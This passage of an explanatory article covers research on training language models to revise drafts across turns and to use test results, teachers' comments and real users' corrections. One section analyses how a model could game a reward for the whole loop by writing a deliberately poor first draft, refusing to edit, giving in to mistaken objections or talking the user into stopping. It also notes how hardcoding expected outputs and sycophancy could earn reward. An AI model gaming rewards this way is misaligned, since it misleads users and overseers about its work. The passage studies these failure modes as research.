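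A grader's verdict on one requirement can also depend on which others it grades at the same time, as *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. This can distort measures of retention, because a requirement can appear to break even though the text hasn't changed. In the podcast review, the grader became more lenient about one requirement between attempts, so some of the apparent progress may have come from the grading.

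Suppose a grader checks ten requirements and has an independent 5% chance of being wrong about each. A notice that meets all ten would get a perfect score only 60% of the time. A notice that misses one would get a perfect score about 3% of the time, so a loop that stops at the first perfect score would have a 15% chance of accepting one of five such drafts. Real errors are probably less independent, since a grader that misreads a sentence once may well misread it again.

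Programs can check the date, price and length, so the model has fewer judgments to get wrong. An experimenter can also have the model grade the same unchanged draft several times. The number of requirements that pass in one grading and fail in a later one shows how much of the failure measured after revisions comes from grading errors.

People's judgements are not a perfect standard either. Of the conversations that failed the automatic check in the customer-service experiment, people judged 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes in the check, since later audits found errors in the benchmark. But a customer might also be satisfied with a refund that the shop's rules forbid, just as the organiser might be satisfied with a notice that says "from £15".

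## Training models to converge

A measure of convergence can also serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score covers only first answers, the model gets no practice at reading a faulty draft, finding what to change and keeping the rest.

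Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Training on single answers raised the model's first-attempt accuracy from 52.6% to 61.8%, but accuracy fell to 59.4% when the model reviewed its answers. The untrained model lost 11.2 points in the same review, so the training did reduce the loss.

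### Copying recorded corrections

The obvious alternative is to collect corrections that worked and train the model to reproduce them. Kumar and colleagues tried this in two ways. STaR used the model's own successful revisions, and the other method paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right after revision. When asking for a revision, they always told the model there might be an error, whether or not there was one.

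The last two columns of this table convert their results into repair and damage rates. The bottom row is their own method, SCoRe.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | $r$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful revisions, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
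| Pairs, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Imitation mostly taught the model to change its answers less, because leaving an answer alone is usually safe. In the fifth row, no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Training also changes how a model answers, so it soon makes different mistakes from the recorded ones. As training on the pairs continued, the model got better at correcting the recorded answers and worse at correcting its new ones. The same thing happened with code. A model trained on pairs repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs that another model had written, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when it reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

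### SCoRe

SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) avoids the mismatch by training the model on answers it has just written, but this alone doesn't remove the tendency to leave answers unchanged. A model can score equally well on the training problems by learning to correct its answers or by giving its best answer first and not changing it. Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning led to the second behaviour, so they split the training into two stages.

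In the first stage, only the second attempt $y_2$ earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt $y_1$ close to what the original model would have written:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat r(y_2) - \beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y_1)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Because the first attempts can hardly improve, the model keeps making its usual mistakes and can raise its score only by correcting them.

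The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement between them:

$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,\big(\hat r(y_2) - \hat r(y_1)\big)$$

Kumar and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the two attempts together earn 3 points if a wrong answer becomes right, 2 if a right answer stays right, 0 if a wrong answer stays wrong, and −1 if a right answer becomes wrong.

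On MATH, the model's second attempt was 11.2 points less accurate than its first before training and 4.4 points more accurate after. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from breaking fewer right answers and 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. On code, most of the improvement came from repairing wrong answers. After Gemini 1.0 Pro was trained on a separate set of short Python problems, its repair rate on HumanEval rose from 17% to 32% and its damage rate fell from 9% to 6%.

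Both stages mattered. Removing the first cut the gain from revision on MATH from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6. If the trained model's rates on MATH stayed constant across rounds, its long-run accuracy would be 86% by the limit formula, compared with 24% for the original model. But Kumar and colleagues trained it for only one round of revision and warn that later rounds may be less effective.

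### Training with test results

SCoRe's model revises without learning anything new about its answer. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, instead trained Llama models to use the results of failed tests. RLEF stands for reinforcement learning from execution feedback, which means feedback from running the program. The model gets up to three attempts at a programming-contest problem. After each one, the software runs a few public tests and adds any failures to the conversation. The loop ends when the public tests pass or the attempts run out, and further private tests then help decide the reward:

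- 1 if the final program passes every test
- −1 if it fails any test
- −0.2 for any reply along the way that contains no valid code.

As in SCoRe, a further penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The conversation shows the expected output of each failed public test, so without the private tests, the model could earn the reward by writing a program that just prints those outputs.

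The table gives the percentage of test problems the model solved when allowed three programs, either written independently or revised in a loop.

| Model | Training | Independent | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | none | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |

The small model is the clearest case. It got slightly worse at writing programs independently and much better at revising them, so better first drafts can't explain its gain. Before training, the models often resubmitted the same program despite the error report.

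Gehring and colleagues tested whether the trained models used the content of the reports by replacing them with results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer programs. With ten conversations per problem, however, the false reports only slightly lowered the chance that at least one conversation would succeed. The models had therefore also learned to try more varied programs.

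The skill carried over to easier Python problems with differently formatted reports. On HumanEval+, the 70B model's score with revision rose from 75.0% to 80.4%. On the contest problems, the same model scored 32.9% with revision after training on single programs, compared with 40.1% after RLEF. Imitating successful repair sessions did not improve the score on those problems.

Newer models need less of this training. The seven models that Arimbur tested repaired code without it. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 67.7% to 90.7% on a second set of short Python problems, though some of that gain comes from having more tries.

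### Rewarding what a reply leads to

If the organiser asks for "a notice for a pottery class", a complete draft looks more helpful than a question about who the class is for. A reward for the immediate reply will usually favour the draft, even if it leads to three corrections that the question would have prevented. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score a reply $m_j$ by the conversations that could follow it:

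$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\Big[R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\,1) + R_{\text{judge}}\Big]$$

During training, a user simulator continues the conversation for a few turns from each candidate reply. $R_{\text{task}}$ measures the final result, such as whether the code passes its tests. The second term penalises long conversations, and $R_{\text{judge}}$ is another model's rating of how interactive the assistant was. Simulating two turns gave a good balance between results and computation.

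The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared one version with the original model prompted to ask questions. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the pass rate for code from 11.0% to 13.0%. The judge's interactivity score for document writing rose more, from 62 to 92 out of 100, but this gain is weaker evidence because the training had rewarded a similar rating.

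Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with the trained model, the original or the prompted one. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. This evidence is stronger than that in most work on training for revision because real people judged the results. But each person had to complete at least eight turns, so the study doesn't show whether someone in a hurry would tolerate the questions.

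Some of the trained model's questions were unnecessary. One participant in the writing study complained of having to repeat information. In a separate test of conversational questions, the model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

### Learning to use spoken corrections

Test reports have a fixed format, but people describe faults in their own words. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained models on conversations with a teacher, which can be a copy of the same model that is also shown the solution. After each wrong answer, the teacher explains the mistake without revealing the correct answer. The model being trained earns a reward if it answers correctly before the turns run out.

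After this training on mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a teacher's feedback nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard mathematics test. It also improved in fields it had not trained on:

| Task with a teacher | Original | Single-answer training | Training with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Programming contests | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Language puzzles | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

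Single-answer training made almost no difference here, which supports the idea that using feedback is partly a separate skill. The trained model also did better on eight of ten other multi-turn tasks that had no teacher, including navigating mazes. But the skill doesn't transfer to every task. The model's score for editing code, the task closest to revising existing work, fell from 21.3 to 18.7.

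The teacher in these conversations knew the solution and responded only when the student's answer was wrong. A student could therefore learn to accept every objection without losing any reward. Klissarov and colleagues say such training might encourage sycophancy, but they did not test this. The 2026 survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* likewise warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow wrong critiques.

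### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to handle instructions split across turns, like those in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They first had each model imitate conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details until it has enough information. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics from 44.7% to 55.6%, but the model tended to keep waiting when it should have answered.

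In the second stage, the model acts as its own teacher. One copy reads all the details in a single message, and the other reads them in a conversation that includes its own earlier replies. Training brings the second copy's token probabilities for the final answer closer to the first copy's. These are the resulting accuracies, in percent:

| Model | One message | In pieces, before | In pieces, after |
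|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

The model's own replies mattered here too. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 60.0% when Chen and colleagues used prewritten replies in the conversation instead. Simply telling it to wait for all the information made it worse, at 31.3%. The smallest model gained, but its accuracy with one complete message fell from 60.2% to 52.6%.

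The training carried over to database queries and calls to other software only after a short extra round with 45 to 201 examples. These examples also taught the required answer format, which explains some of the improvement.

The simulated users in the main tests never corrected themselves. In a small additional test, they gave false values and corrected them later, just as the organiser might change £12 to £15. After training, Llama 3.1 8B got 69.5% right, close to its 71.0% on the same problems without the false values. That is encouraging, although the researchers don't report how the untrained model did.

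It is harder to tell when a model should stop waiting for instructions and draft a notice than when it should try to solve a mathematics problem. The problem becomes solvable at a definite point, but there is no way to tell which of the organiser's requests will be her last. She may also need to read a draft to discover that she dislikes a jolly tone, so a model that always waited for complete instructions would withhold the draft that helps her give them.

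Others have trained models for the same situation with reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) includes conversations that end before the last piece of the request arrives, and rewards the model for declining to answer those. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) adds a reward for replies that the original model would be likely to give if it received the whole request at once. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026), the model rewrites a short memory at every turn instead of reading the full history, and this gave a stronger training signal.

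### Learning from real users' corrections

Chat services already hold large numbers of corrections. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, analysed WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again with a clarification or other feedback in 26.5% of all messages and in 83% of those after the fifth turn. *WildReward* (2026) reports negative feedback in only 17% of follow-up messages. The figures differ partly because Jin and colleagues also counted users who merely refined their request.

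Jin and colleagues had a model use these messages to rewrite the unsatisfactory replies, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. The training also used a summary of each user's preferences. Without these summaries, corrections from users who preferred a serious tone (84.5% of a sample of 5,000) could impose that tone on everyone, including the 4.9% who preferred a casual one.

Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the training conversations behind that gain used simulated users who pointed out which step was wrong. For the real conversations, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced the assistant's replies with new ones generated by Llama, so a user's complaint could refer to a fault that the new reply didn't have.

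Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewrite. They compare the probability of each token in the original reply with and without the user's next message $o$:

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before token $y_i$. Suppose the model gave "from" a 30% probability when it wrote "from £15", but would give it only 3% with the complaint "the price is exactly £15" in its context. Then $A_i = \log 0.1 \approx -2.3$, and training makes "from" less likely there. $A_i$ stays near zero for words that the complaint doesn't affect, so the correction applies mainly to the faulty part.

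After training on 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3 8B improved slightly on every test. For example, its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Qwen3 4B gained 8.2 points on a test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 on hard prompts.

The comments can also come from another model. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model on a critic's step-by-step comments. The trained model scored 16.1 points higher than when it was trained with only a right-or-wrong reward, and 5.3 points higher than when it was trained with the reference solution. The comments mainly changed the tokens where the reasoning had failed.

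These methods mostly use past corrections to improve the model's first answers. The organiser may then need fewer rounds of correction, but the model hasn't necessarily become better at revising when she does correct it.

Feedback from real users is also unreliable. *WildReward* mentions users who complained when a model had rightly refused a request. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a stronger model wrote two new answers after a complaint, one from scratch and one using the feedback. Even when a scoring model could read the feedback, it preferred the answer that used the feedback in only 44% of comparisons.

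Praise can mislead training too. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had very small models work for simulated users by day and train each night on the attempts that seemed successful. One version counted polite thanks after failed shopping tasks as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed. In customer-service tasks, where the user couldn't see whether the work was done, 80% of the examples chosen from users' reactions were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. An organiser who thanks the model for a notice that says "from £15" would give it the same kind of misleading feedback.

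### A reward for the whole loop

A reward for convergence would have to cover the final result and what happened on the way. Suppose a notice has $n$ requirements, $M_t$ is the set that draft $t$ meets, and the loop ends after $T$ drafts. One possible reward, made up for illustration, is:

$$R = C + \frac{a}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}|M_{t+1}\setminus M_t| - \frac{b}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}|M_t\setminus M_{t+1}| - c\,(T-1)$$

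$C$ is 1 if the last draft meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The first sum counts the requirements fixed, the second counts those broken, and the last term subtracts a penalty for each round. With $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.8$ and $c = 0.05$, loop A from the previous section, which fixed one requirement per round, scores 1.15. Loop B, which alternated between two incomplete drafts, scores −0.60.

A model could exploit every part of this formula:

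- **Repair:** A perfect first draft earns 1.00, but a draft that misses all four requirements and fixes them in the next round earns 1.35. The model profits from a deliberately poor start.
- **Damage:** Suppose a draft meets two of four requirements. A revision has a 30% chance of repairing a third and a 10% chance of breaking each of the first two. Leaving aside later rounds, it earns 0.03 for repairs and loses 0.04 for damage on average, so returning the draft unchanged pays better.
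- **Completion, judged by the user:** If the organiser's approval decides what counts as right, changing "Friday" to "Thursday" when she objects earns full marks.
- **Completion, judged by tests:** A program that only looks for "£15" will accept "from £15".
- **Rounds:** If the chance of finishing in another round is below 5%, the model saves more by persuading her to stop.

A simple fix for the first problem is to credit requirements that the first draft already meets at the same rate as later repairs. The perfect first draft then earns 1.40, while the deliberately poor one still earns 1.35. SCoRe's bonus has the same weakness in theory, since a wrong answer that becomes right earns more than two right answers. In practice, first-attempt accuracy on MATH was 60.0% with or without the bonus, so the model apparently didn't learn to answer wrongly at first on purpose.

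The other problems are harder. A smaller damage penalty encourages editing, but if it falls below the repair credit, the model can gain reward by breaking a requirement and repairing it again. Hidden tests help with code, as in RLEF, but not with tone. Teaching a model to resist mistaken objections requires conversations that contain some and a reliable record of which objections were mistaken, which is possible for facts like the day of the week but not for matters of taste.

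### Failures that training leaves alone

Existing methods mainly target plateaus and missing information. RLEF and training with a teacher both reward a model for acting on error reports, while *CollabLLM* and *Found in Conversation* reward it for handling incomplete requests.

SCoRe is the main exception, because its bonus penalises damage directly. Its prompt also suggested a possible error after both right and wrong answers, much like asking "Are you sure?" every time. The fall in the damage rate from 30% to 2.3% therefore suggests that training can make a model less likely to give up a right answer in response to vague doubt. The result doesn't show how the model would respond to a specific false claim, such as "Isn't that a Thursday?"

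Researchers have paid much less attention to later changes that damage a correct result. RLEF ends a conversation once the public tests pass, and training with a teacher ends it at the first right answer, so neither gives the model practice at, for example, adding a line about parking to a finished notice without losing the date. RLEF also scores only the final program, so the model isn't penalized for breaking a feature in the second attempt and restoring it in the third. Dorfman and colleagues came closer to training this skill with an image editor that learned from series of its own edits, since it had to preserve objects that later instructions didn't mention.

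This training also mostly doesn't cover slow drift or the loss of old instructions over dozens of rounds, because its conversations are short. The agents that learned to edit their own context worked in longer sessions, but nobody corrected them during those sessions. A more direct approach would be to continue each training conversation after the first success, send several new requests, and reward the model only if the earlier requirements are still met. FeatureLoop's staged coding tasks already include the tests this would need, but a separate set of tasks would have to be kept out of training for evaluation.
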